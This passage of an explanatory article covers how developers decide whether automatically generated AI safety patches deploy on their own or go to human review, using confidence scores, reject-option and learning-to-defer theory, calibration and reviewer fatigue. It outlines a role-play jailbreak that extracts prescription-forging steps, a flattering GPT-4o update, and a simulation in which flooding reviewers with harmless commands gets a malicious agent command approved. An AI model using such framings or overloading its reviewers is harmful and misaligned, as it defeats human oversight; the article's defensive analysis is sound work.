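# Routing AI safety patches between automatic deployment and human review by confidence

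## Safety patches and what confidence in one means

A safety patch is a change to a deployed AI system that is meant to stop a known failure. These systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents. The typical failure is a jailbreak, a prompt whose unusual wording gets the model to produce something its developer has forbidden. Developers look for jailbreaks by red teaming, which means attacking their own system. People used to do most of this by hand, but automated pipelines now generate the attacks, identify which ones succeed and, in some versions, write and test the patches too. As a result, proposed fixes can accumulate faster than people can read them.

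A developer in that position has to decide which patches need a person's approval. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) covers 274 papers and sorts security agents into four levels of autonomy. A level 0 system only recommends, a level 1 system assists a human operator, a level 2 system does parts of the work but waits for approval at critical points, and a level 3 system acts from end to end with little or no human involvement. The survey finds that defensive agents often still depend on human approval where offensive ones do not. Routing by confidence mixes levels 2 and 3. The system gives each patch a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 offered as the probability that a stated claim is true. A rule called the gate deploys the patch if the score is high enough and otherwise defers, sending the patch to a reviewer.

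### One patch, from attack to gate

In an invented example, an online pharmacy runs a chat assistant for its customers. Overnight, an attack generator, itself a language model, tries several thousand prompts on the assistant, and one works. It asks for a scene in a stage play in which a character explains how to forge a prescription, and the assistant writes the scene with usable instructions.

A second model, the judge, reads the response and marks the attack a success with a confidence of 0.98. The attack success rate is the share of all attempts that the judge marks as obtaining the forbidden behaviour. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) warns that the rate from one session may not reproduce in the next, so a careful pipeline would run the successful prompt again a few times before going on.

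The patch in this example is a filter rule that blocks any message containing "play", "scene" or "script" together with "prescription". The pipeline tests it by running the original attack, 200 reworded versions of the attack and 1,000 ordinary customer messages through the patched assistant. From the results, it derives a confidence of 0.95 that the rule stops the attack and its variants, and 0.96 that nothing else broke. Both exceed the gate's threshold of 0.90.

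Real pipelines arrange these steps differently. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the security company Sangfor has run in production since April 2026 to update a guard model, a classifier that screens another model's traffic for harm. Security staff first confirm that a flaw is real and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Software then writes about 4,000 training examples, retrains the guard model and applies a fixed rule. The new version deploys if it reaches an F1 of 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one. F1 penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. A version that scores below 90 goes back for new data, and after a second failure a person takes over.

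That gate uses test results rather than a probability, and the guard model's own confidence is used only to select training examples. The system in *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) has no confidence gate and deploys each automatically written filter rule once it passes a format check. Neither system scores a whole patch as the pharmacy's does, so much of the evidence on such scores has to come from their components.

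### Four kinds of patch

Filter rules have the narrowest effect because they sit outside the model and act only on messages that match them. Slater's system writes both text patterns, like the pharmacy's, and similarity rules, which block a message when its numerical representation is close to that of a stored example. Operators can turn each rule on or off separately from a dashboard, so undoing a bad one doesn't affect anything else.

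A system prompt, the text an operator places before every conversation, is about as easy to restore, but an edit to it affects every user. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's model GPT-4o flatter people excessively. Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee on a first fix that went out overnight. The employee attributed the problem to a system message with "unintended behavior effects". The old text included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preferences.

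Retraining a classifier can change its verdict on any message, including messages unrelated to the attack, and developers can't undo just one of the things it learned. They can, however, restore the previous version. Ming and colleagues make this easy by training every version from the same base model on all the data so far, so a discarded round does not affect later versions. Developers can also update a classifier more often if it is separate from the main model, because retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) observe in *JailbreaksOverTime* that the defences inside such models are often months behind the latest jailbreaks.

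Fine-tuning trains the main model further and has the widest reach, since it may alter any answer on any subject. Reversing it means replacing the entire model, and users keep getting the bad version until that is done. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) dates the flattering update to April 25 and the start of its rollback to April 28.

Some patches don't fit neatly into any of these categories. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) train a prefix of 50 artificial tokens that goes in front of every input and pushes an existing model toward the behaviour of a safer one. The prefix adds 0.003% to Llama-2-7B's parameter count. Removing it restores the original model exactly, but while it is in place it acts as broadly as a system prompt.

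Easy reversal protects only against damage that somebody notices. Users complain within days about a model that flatters everyone, but a rule that turns away a few dozen pharmacy customers a day could run unnoticed for months.

### What waiting costs

A flaw can still be exploited while its patch waits for review. If forty people a day use the stage-play prompt and the queue is three days long, the assistant gives out about 120 sets of forging instructions before the patch is reviewed. Slater argues for automatic deployment because a system with fixed defences remains vulnerable until people patch it and release the new version.

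By Sangfor's figures, closing a new threat by hand took 40 to 90 hours, and the pipeline takes 16 to 24. Staff used to manage three or four threats a month, whereas the pipeline closed 14 of the 15 that came up between April and June 2026. The manual hours include labelling data and retraining, so they overstate the delay that a reviewer's approval alone would add. Even a short review matters to a developer on a tight schedule. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) argue for the safety of a hypothetical AI assistant whose developer retrains its models and classifiers on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. A patch that waited over a weekend would break that schedule. They also allow a month to correct the deployment once measured risk starts to climb toward the limit, though they call that figure an arbitrary stand-in.

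The harm from delaying a patch for human review depends on who else knows about the flaw. Sangfor's staff learn of threats from customer traffic, client reports and public papers, so outsiders usually have the attack already. An attack prompt that only an internal generator has found may stay unknown to outsiders for weeks, and waiting does little harm during that time. The right confidence threshold for automatic deployment depends on the harm from delay as well as the harm a bad patch would do.

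### Three claims behind one score

A confidence score for a safety patch can refer to any of three claims: that the attack is real, that the patch stops it and its variants, or that the patch does no other damage.

Whether an attack is real depends first on what counts as harm. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition. They then ran eight automated evaluators on the same outputs. Of 520 responses from one model, one classifier counted 1.9% as successful attacks, another counted 7.7%, and a human annotator counted 5.0%. Some of the difference came from errors, such as flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs. Some arose because certain evaluators check whether the model did what the prompt asked, while others check whether the output could hurt anyone. A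 scene with forging steps that would not fool a pharmacist counts as a successful attack by the first test but not the second. The text of a reply is even weaker evidence for agents, which act as well as write. *GreyZone* (2026) notes that a response that looks compliant does not establish that the action took place, and that real effects may leave no trace in the response.

A judge's false positives matter more when successful attacks are rare. In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) give an example with assumed figures. Out of 1,000 attack attempts, 50 succeed. The judge catches 90% of those, which is 45, but it also wrongly flags 30% of the 950 failures, which is 285. Only 45 of the 330 reported jailbreaks, about one in seven, are real. So most of the attacks a judge passes on for patching can be false positives even if it classifies most responses correctly.

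Evidence that a patch works has to cover more than the prompt that led to it. The pharmacy's rule is certain to block the original message, but it does nothing about a request for a short film in which somebody fakes a doctor's note. *Rapid Response* (2024), an early study of quick fixes for jailbreaks, therefore reports the attack success rate against each defence separately for the observed strategy and for an unseen variant of it. The two results can differ enough to affect whether a patch passes a gate. Sangfor's guard model scored 97.00 on live attacks that hid requests in mathematical symbols, but 92.36, below the bar of 95, on attacks of the same type reproduced from a published method. The gap was similar for attacks in classical Chinese (96.65 and 93.96 when that patch shipped), but there was almost none for role-play attacks.

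The claim that a patch does no other damage is the hardest to support, because there is no limit to what it might break. The most common damage is over-refusal, the blocking of legitimate requests. Slater tested the guard model Llama Guard 4 on 520 attacks and 520 harmless prompts; it caught 92% of the attacks but also flagged 43% of the harmless prompts. The pharmacy's problem is subtler. Many customers call a prescription a "script", and some use both words in one message. If two messages in a thousand do, a test on 1,000 ordinary messages has about one chance in seven of containing none of them, yet at 20,000 messages a day the rule would turn away 40 customers. Damage can also occur outside the area a patch targets. Sangfor's patch against gambling requests passed the gate, but the guard model's F1 on a general benchmark, OpenAIM, fell from 77.75 to 73.76. The next round recovered most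 of that loss, and some of the movement may be ordinary variation between training runs.

If the three claims are independent, the probability that all hold is the product of their scores, 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.96, or about 0.89. This is below the 0.90 threshold, even though each score is above it, so the pharmacy's patch goes to a reviewer.

The claims are unlikely to be independent. A broader rule stops more variants but also blocks more customers, so a patch that succeeds at one is more likely to fail at the other. With these numbers, this dependence hardly matters. If the three scores are correct, the probability that all three claims are true is between 1 − (0.02 + 0.05 + 0.04) = 0.89 and 0.95, the lowest of the three scores.

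The larger danger is that the scores are wrong together. Suppose the judge misclassifies a harmless scene as a successful attack. The pipeline writes a rule against the scene, the same judge then finds a refusal in its place, and the test passes. Both scores are now high, but the patch has fixed no flaw. A second judge helps only if it errs on different cases. In an example from Noumi and colleagues, an independent second judge raises the share of genuine findings from 14% to 57%, while one that repeats the first judge's mistakes adds nothing. They expect judges from the same model family to tend to repeat each other's mistakes.

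Models from different families can still make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how two sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other or contradicted it. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel carried about as much information as 2.2 independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same quality would almost never have been wrong. People disagree about these language questions, as they do about harm, so models judging harm probably make overlapping errors too, though the amount of overlap may differ.

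### Calibration and discrimination

Whether a score is useful at a gate depends on two properties. The first is calibration, which means that scores match frequencies. In an example from *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), it rains on 60% of the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain. In symbols, E[y | p(x) = v] = v for every score v that the forecaster issues, where y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Because this is an average over many cases, another forecaster could give one of those days a 30% chance and also be calibrated. If the scorer that gave the pharmacy's patch 0.89 is calibrated, 89% of the patches with that score are good, but this one may not be.

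Discrimination is how well the scores rank true claims above false ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table shows four invented scorers applied to the same 200 patches, 180 good and 20 bad, with a gate that deploys every patch scoring 0.95 or above.

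| Scorer | Scores it gives | Deployed | Bad among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.90 to all 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibrated, ranks fairly well | 0.99 to 100 (99 good); 0.81 to 100 (81 good) | 100 | 1 |
| Perfect ranking, not calibrated | 0.51 to the 180 good; 0.49 to the 20 bad | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfident at the top | 0.99 to 150 (138 good); 0.84 to 50 (42 good) | 150 | 12 |

The constant score of 0.90 is perfectly calibrated, since 90% of the patches are good, but it is useless for routing. A threshold above 0.90 sends all 200 patches to reviewers, and any other threshold deploys all 200, including the 20 bad ones. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that, under every previously known calibration measure, always reporting the base rate did at least as well as honest case-by-case forecasting. A low calibration error is therefore weak evidence that a gate can separate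 good patches from bad ones.

The scorer with the perfect ranking is the reverse case, which *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes in general terms. A threshold of 0.50 would separate its patches without error, but someone would first have to check a sample of patches to find that threshold.

The overconfident scorer is the most dangerous. Its scores imply that one or two of the 150 automatically deployed patches are bad, but twelve are. Its expected calibration error, a common measure of the average gap between score and observed frequency over all cases, is only about 0.05. The gate automatically deploys only patches with high scores, and an average over all scores can hide a large gap in that range.

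Both properties hold only for the kind of cases they were measured on. Distribution shift is a difference between those cases and the ones the gate now handles. Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data, and its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges fall to near chance as attacks, target models and topics vary. A patch can also cause a shift when it changes the model whose answers are being scored. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) tested this on successive versions of open models answering trivia questions. Over all the questions, one common confidence method nearly matched a scorer trained on the later versions (AUC 0.886 against 0.890), but it fell further behind on questions that one version got right and another got wrong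 (0.760 against 0.825). Trivia is far from safety, but the questions on which the versions differ are the study's closest equivalent to the behaviour a patch is meant to change.

A confidence score can also affect the human reviewer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of checking it oneself. A reviewer who sees "0.89" next to the approve button on the pharmacy's patch may read the rule less closely than one who sees only the rule, and so miss the problem with "script".

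This affects how to count the twelve bad patches in the table. If reviewers would have caught two of them, automatic deployment saves 150 reviews and the delay they cause, but lets two extra bad patches through. If reviewers would have caught eleven, it lets eleven extra through for the same savings, which is a much worse trade. Evidence on any gate therefore has to show how many of the patches above its threshold are bad and how many of those a reviewer would have caught.

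## The theory of when to hand a decision to a person

In 1957 C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off that a gate makes, using machines that read printed characters and could reject a character instead of guessing. Chow's later paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), described the best rule for rejecting, and most work on the subject still starts from it. In the model that *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits to Chow, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a fixed loss c. If the machine's best answer has probability p of being right, answering has an average loss of 1 − p, so the machine should answer when p is above 1 − c and reject when it is below. When a mistake is a hundred times as bad as a rejection, c is 0.01 and the machine should answer only if p is above 99%.

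Lowering the confidence threshold automates more decisions and lets more errors through. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 patches with accurate confidence scores, 600 score 0.99, 300 score 0.96 and 100 score 0.80.

| Lowest score deployed | Share deployed automatically | Bad patches among them | Error rate among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60% | 6 of 600 | 1.0% |
| 0.96 | 90% | 18 of 900 | 2.0% |
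| 0.80 | 100% | 38 of 1,000 | 3.8% |

The number of bad patches in the table can be calculated from the scores alone (600 × 0.01 + 300 × 0.04 = 18), without inspecting any patches. Chow showed that, in general, the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. This only works if the scores are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. A developer could similarly set a higher threshold for retrained classifiers than for filter rules if the classifiers' scores tend to be too high.

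Selective classification handles the same trade-off by limiting how often the machine may reject a case, rather than by penalizing each rejection. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) point out in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that it makes no assumptions about who handles the rejected cases. If reviewers can read only 100 of the 1,000 patches, the developer deploys the other 900, including 18 bad ones. The developer can also set a limit on the error rate instead. Here, a 1% limit allows 60% of the patches to be deployed automatically. Conformal methods can turn such a limit into a statistical guarantee under certain conditions.

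### Reviewers make mistakes too

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every rejection. This is reasonable if the person who takes over is equally reliable on every case, but people rarely are. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly*. This method trains the machine to minimise the sum of its own errors on the cases it keeps and the person's errors on the cases it hands over. They prove that learning to defer reduces to ordinary rejection when the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

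Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising a type without pigment. Chow's rule would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising that type, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. Patches can raise the same problem. A reviewer who has worked in a pharmacy would quickly see that a rule against the word "script" will block customers, but may not be able to help with a patch against attacks in classical Chinese.

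Madras and colleagues tested the idea on data about criminal defendants and hospital patients, using a second model to simulate the human decision-maker. In one test, they gave this simulated decision-maker information that the first model lacked, then flipped 30% of its answers for one group, such as younger defendants, which made it less accurate overall than the first model. Still, the best combinations of the two were more accurate than either alone, because the system had learned to keep more of the cases from the group with flipped answers and hand over more of the others. Since all the decision-makers in their tests were simulated, the results show that the method can exploit a pattern of errors but don't show whether real reviewers' errors follow such a pattern.

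Mozannar and Sontag derive the ideal rule for when all mistakes are equally bad. The machine should hand a case to a person when the person is at least as likely to be right about it. A machine with a 70% chance of being right should keep the case if the reviewer's chance is 60%, but one with a 95% chance should hand it over if the reviewer's chance is 98%.

### Training the machine and the gate together

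To learn this rule from data, Mozannar and Sontag define the loss of the whole system. Let x be the evidence about a case, y the correct verdict, h(x) the machine's verdict and e the reviewer's verdict. The gate r(x) is 1 if the case goes to the reviewer and 0 if the machine decides. The expression 1{…} equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The loss is then

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{e ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ].

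This is just the average number of mistakes, but it is hard to minimise. Training normally improves a model through many small adjustments that each lower the loss slightly. Here, a small adjustment usually changes no verdicts, so the number of mistakes stays the same, and when a verdict does flip, the number jumps. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) proves that the problem is NP-hard even when the machine and the gate are both simple linear rules and some pair of them makes no mistakes. No known algorithm solves all large instances of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time.

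Mozannar and Sontag therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. The model assigns a weight w to each possible verdict and one more to deferral, and the weights sum to 1. The loss on a case is

−log w(y) − 1{e = y} · log w(defer).

The first term pushes weight toward the correct verdict, and the second pushes it toward deferral, but only on cases that the reviewer got right. If q is the reviewer's chance of being right given the evidence, the weights that minimise the average loss are P(v | x)/(1 + q) for each verdict v and q/(1 + q) for deferral. The denominators are the same, so choosing the largest weight means choosing the machine or the reviewer, whichever is more likely to be right. Suppose the machine gives a patch a 0.90 chance of being good. With a reviewer who is right 80% of the time, the weight on "good" is 0.90/1.80 = 0.50 and the weight on deferral is 0.80/1.80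 = 0.44, so the machine decides. With a reviewer who is right 95% of the time, the weights are 0.46 and 0.49, so the patch goes to the reviewer.

A surrogate with this property is consistent, meaning that minimising it also minimises the true loss, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. This guarantee does not extend to limited models. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that minimising this surrogate loss, or several of its successors, can fail to find a perfect pair of machine and gate even when the model can represent one.

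Training both parts together helps most when the machine is weak. In 200 trials on artificial data with linear models, Mozannar and Sontag's method beat a simpler method that trains the two parts separately and compares their confidence, by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Joint training focused the model on the cases that the simulated expert could not handle. On a task of labelling tweets as hateful, offensive or neither, the gap was only half a point (92.9% against 92.4%). That task is the closest of theirs to judging harm, so a developer with a capable ready-made judge may lose little by adding a gate and leaving the judge unchanged.

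The simpler method also had a problem on the tweets. The simulated expert was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. The difference between the two groups' false positive rates was 0.03 for the expert, 0.23 for the classifier, and 0.45 for the system that combined them. A developer who tests a judge and its reviewers separately could miss a bias that appears only when they work together.

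### The patch gate in numbers

Deploying a bad patch usually costs far more than reviewing a good one, so a patch gate needs costs as well as probabilities. Let p be the chance that the patch is good, L the loss from deploying a bad one, c the cost of a review, m the share of bad patches that reviewers miss and d the cost of delaying a good patch. Deploying automatically costs (1 − p)L on average. Review costs c, plus pd for the delay, plus (1 − p)mL for the bad patches that reviewers approve. Automatic deployment is cheaper when

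(1 − p)(1 − m)L < c + pd.

The left side is the harm a review would prevent, and the right side is the cost of the review. Solving for p gives the threshold, p > [(1 − m)L − c] / [(1 − m)L + d]. Every cost in the table is a multiple of the cost of one review, so c is always 1.

| L | m | d | Deploy automatically above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0 | 2 | 0.971 |
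| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.999 |

The first row is Chow's rule. The last two rows show why one threshold for all patches makes little sense. An easily reversed filter rule might have an L of 20, while a fine-tuned model might have an L of 1,000.

The harm from delay can justify deploying a patch automatically even when its score is fairly low. With L = 100 and perfect reviewers, the pharmacy's patch from the earlier example, which scored 0.89, would deploy automatically only if the loss from delay exceeded the cost of about 11 reviews. A loss that large is plausible when an attack is already in use, but not when only the pipeline has found it.

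In the second row, less reliable reviewers lead to more automatic deployment because a review that catches only half of the bad patches is worth half as much, so fewer patches justify its cost. This doesn't make the system safer. With perfect reviewers, the gate would send all 1,000 patches from the earlier batch to review (at exactly 0.99 the two options cost the same, and the rule sends ties to a person). The total cost would be 1,000, and no bad patch would get through. If reviewers miss half of the bad patches, the gate deploys the 600 patches that scored 0.99, including 6 bad ones, and reviewers approve 16 of the 32 bad patches among the other 400. The total cost is then 2,600, made up of 400 for reviews and 2,200 for harm. Reviewing everything would cost 2,900, so the lower threshold saves 300, but making the reviewers perfect would save a further 1,600.

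The value of m should be reviewers' miss rate for bad patches at the given score, not their average across all scores. A bad patch that scores 0.99 has passed every automatic test, and a reviewer who looks mainly at the test results will probably pass it too. If reviewers miss 90% of bad patches at 0.99 but only 20% at 0.85, review stops few of the bad patches at the higher score and most of them at the lower one. The formula also leaves out good patches that reviewers wrongly reject, which count against review in the same way as delay.

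It also doesn't include the option of discarding a patch. Madras and colleagues describe a version with two thresholds, where the machine decides "yes" above the upper one, "no" below the lower one, and defers to a person in between. The lower threshold in Sangfor's gate has a similar role. Suppose that wrongly discarding a good patch costs as much as 20 reviews, and that reviewers are perfect and cause no delay. If p is the probability that the patch is good, discarding is cheaper than reviewing when 20p < 1, or p < 0.05.

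### What a wrong score costs

Every threshold in the table depends on p being right. Of the 600 patches that scored 0.99, 6 should be bad, but if only 95% are good, 30 are bad. If reviewers miss half of the bad patches, the expected loss is 600 from deploying all the patches automatically and 900 from reviewing them (600 for the reviews and 300 for the bad patches that reviewers approve). The gate therefore deploys them, but the actual loss is 3,000, which is 900 more than the 2,100 that would have been lost with review. The routing doesn't reveal the error, because the gate works as designed and nobody examines the patches it deploys.

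The gate also has to identify the cases where the reviewer is more accurate than the machine. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that a gate makes the best possible choices only if its estimates are fine-grained enough to separate these cases from those where the machine is more accurate. This is harder when the reviewer's knowledge is more specialised, and a gate that could predict the reviewer's verdicts perfectly would make the reviewer unnecessary.

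The gate can't route patches optimally when the reviewer relies on information the gate doesn't have. Suppose the machine is right on 90% of a group of patches that the gate can't distinguish. On half of them, the reviewer knows the customers involved and is right 99% of the time. On the other half, the reviewer is right 75% of the time. The reviewer's average is 87%, so the gate leaves every decision to the machine and the system is right 90% of the time. A gate that could distinguish the two halves would send the first to the reviewer and reach 94.5%. This matters for patches because local knowledge, such as what customers call a prescription, is one of the main reasons to involve a person.

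### When reviewers can't keep up

Reviewing one patch delays the patches behind it, by an amount that depends on the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models a system that either releases a language model's answer or sends it to experts who work through a queue. The best policy is to defer when the expected loss from an error exceeds the loss from the review, including the extra waiting it will cause. The confidence threshold for release therefore falls as the queue grows. If an error has a loss of L = 100 and reviewers are perfect, a review loss of 1 when the queue is empty gives a threshold of 0.99. If the added waiting raises the review loss to 5, the threshold drops to 0.95. When the experts' queue is full, the system releases every answer unreviewed. A developer could instead hold a patch back, but that would leave the flaw open.

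The model's accuracy at each level of confidence is unknown at the start, and the system receives the correct answer only for cases it defers. If the model happens to be right on the first few cases at some level, a system that relies on average accuracy will stop sending that level to experts, and its overestimate will never be corrected. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, which rises only as reviewed cases accumulate. They prove that the extra loss from having to learn the accuracies, compared with a policy that is given them from the start, grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of cases.

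One test of the method used small Qwen models that answered each question 20 times, with the share of matching answers as the confidence score. The test simulated 100,000 queries and a queue that held at most eight. On two sets of mathematics problems, the score was informative, and a policy that took it at face value did about as well as the basic version of the method. On medical exam questions, the score was nearly useless. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. The policy that took the score at face value had 20 to 65 times as much extra cost on these questions as the best learning method. The simulated experts never made mistakes, so the comparison doesn't include any harm from reviewer errors.

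Content moderators face a similar problem, since they see only the posts an algorithm selects. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) proposes an algorithm that balances three losses: errors from learning only from the selected posts, harm from posts that nobody reviews, and delay in the queue.

Long queues also tire people. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this using 125 commands that a coding agent might run, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. A language model scored each command for risk, and a guard either allowed it or sent it to a person. Turan treated allowing a forbidden command as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The best policy under this weighting was to send almost everything to the person because, as with the overconfident scorer described earlier, a few dangerous commands had received very low risk scores. Overall, the guard still ranked the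 commands much better than chance. The area under its risk–coverage curve, which averages the error rate over all levels of automation, was 0.37. Because two-thirds of the commands were dangerous, a random ranking would score about 0.66 and a perfect one about 0.30.

Turan then simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews and loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%.

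| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Best share to send to review | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, reviewing everything was less safe than reviewing about two-thirds. As Turan says, this follows from the assumed fatigue curve, and the best share would be higher for a reviewer who tired more slowly. But the simulation does account for how each additional review raises m for all later reviews, which the simple formula misses because it holds m constant.

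Attackers could exploit reviewer fatigue. In a further simulation, Turan hid one malicious command among harmless ones, with a reviewer who began to tire after 25 reviews. When the guard sent 88% of routine commands to review, 50 harmless commands got the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it sent only 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless commands. A red-teaming pipeline that collects attacks from customer traffic might be vulnerable to the same attack, since anyone who can trigger many trivial patches can fill the review queue.

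*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) turns these ideas into operating rules. It recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer and risk level, and slowing the system, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers when the load exceeds it. It would let automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and reserve human review for actions that are irreversible, novel or low in confidence. It also recommends inserting known errors into the review stream to measure how many of them reviewers catch. For a patch gate, this would measure m directly. If reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted bad patches, m is about 0.25.

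### Reviewers who change

Several designs from 2026 adjust the gate as reviewers become more or less reliable. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) gives the gate a running count of the cases it has sent to the person. The simulated reviewers improve at first, peak and then decline. One starts at 90% accuracy, reaches 100% and falls toward 70%. The gate learns by trial and error which cases to defer and when, within upper and lower limits on the total number. On four image datasets, the method was more accurate than earlier ones at the same level of automation, including with fatigue patterns absent from its training data.

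In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) describe a gate that uses whether the reviewer was right on recent cases, without assuming a particular fatigue curve. They trained it on sequences of 50 images with simulated reviewers whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators over a session. System accuracy rose from 90.4% to 93.7% for the annotator who drifted most and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the steadiest. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' actual answers, but with only 200 answers per annotator, the smallest gain could have been due to chance.

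Most of the improvement came from learning how a reviewer's accuracy typically changes over a session. Withholding all feedback on the reviewer's answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when a reviewer departed from the usual pattern, but that is also when a gate is least likely to have feedback, because it can measure a reviewer's accuracy only on the cases it defers. If it has stopped deferring to a tired reviewer, it can't detect when that reviewer recovers. In a second experiment, on chest X-rays, the average AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.84, but Mou and colleagues had deliberately exaggerated the drift to make the methods easier to tell apart. Real drift can still be large. In a study they cite of 197 radiologists, specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

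The available experts and their skills can also change over time. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. After each decision, the system receives only the result of the option it chose, so it sometimes picks an option at random to keep learning about the others. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the system's average loss approaches that of the best fixed strategy. In a test on 100,000 news articles with three simulated experts, the system learned to send articles to experts who knew the topic, even as their specialities and availability changed.

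Random choice is risky for patches because it would occasionally deploy one despite good reason to doubt it. The cautious estimates of Saketos and colleagues suit patches better because their system explores only by requesting more reviews. A developer could get much of the same benefit by sending a random sample of high-scoring patches to reviewers and comparing the scores with their verdicts.

### Which assumptions fail for patches

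Using the formula requires knowing the costs, and L is especially hard to estimate because it depends on how quickly somebody notices the damage. At 40 customers a day, the pharmacy's rule turns away 120 if the company finds out in three days and 3,600 if it takes ninety. If the first outcome costs as much as 20 reviews, the second costs as much as 600, and the threshold moves from 0.95 to 0.998. Turan's result also depended on a guess, that the cost ratio was 50 to 1. At a lower ratio, the guard could have decided more cases by itself.

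Most of these methods also learn from thousands of past cases with known outcomes. Saketos and colleagues simulated 100,000 queries, whereas Sangfor's pipeline handled 15 threats in a quarter. At that rate, it would take years to measure how often a score of 0.95 is right. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) reduces part of this need for data. Its system can use as few as 20 labelled decisions by a reviewer to learn that reviewer's strengths and predict how they would handle other cases. However, it was tested on ten artificial experts with very regular habits, and it still needs a large set of cases with known correct answers. Such a set is rarely available for patches, because the damage they do can go unnoticed.

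Work on fatigue and drift relaxes the assumption that reviewers are stable, but nearly all of it uses simulated reviewers, whose accuracy depends on workload, time or the type of case, and never on the machine's score. With real reviewers, automation bias could raise m in the cases where the machine's confidence is highest.

Patches also depend on one another. Two filter rules that are harmless on their own can block a lot of legitimate traffic together, and patches from one generator can share a flaw. Suppose the 600 patches that scored 0.99 come in six groups of 100, each built from one template, and each template has a 1% chance of being faulty. The expected number of bad patches is still 6, but there is about a 94% chance that none are bad and a 6% chance that at least 100 are. A developer could run such a gate for months, see no failures and wrongly conclude that the threshold was too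 strict.

Finally, attackers respond to what a developer deploys. Saketos and colleagues assume that each case arrives independently of earlier decisions. Dang and colleagues allow the cases to arrive in any order, even an adversarial one, but fix that order before the system makes its first decision. A patch that blocks one attack gives attackers a reason to look for another, so past patches may be a poor guide to how well the next one will work.

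## Statistical guarantees for a deployment threshold, and what breaks them

A developer can check a deployment threshold on patches that careful reviewers have already labelled good or bad. If a share p of the patches above the threshold are bad, a random sample of n of them contains no bad ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, this probability falls below 5% at n = 299, so a developer who checks 299 independent patches from above the threshold and finds no bad ones can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are bad. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires 2,995 patches.

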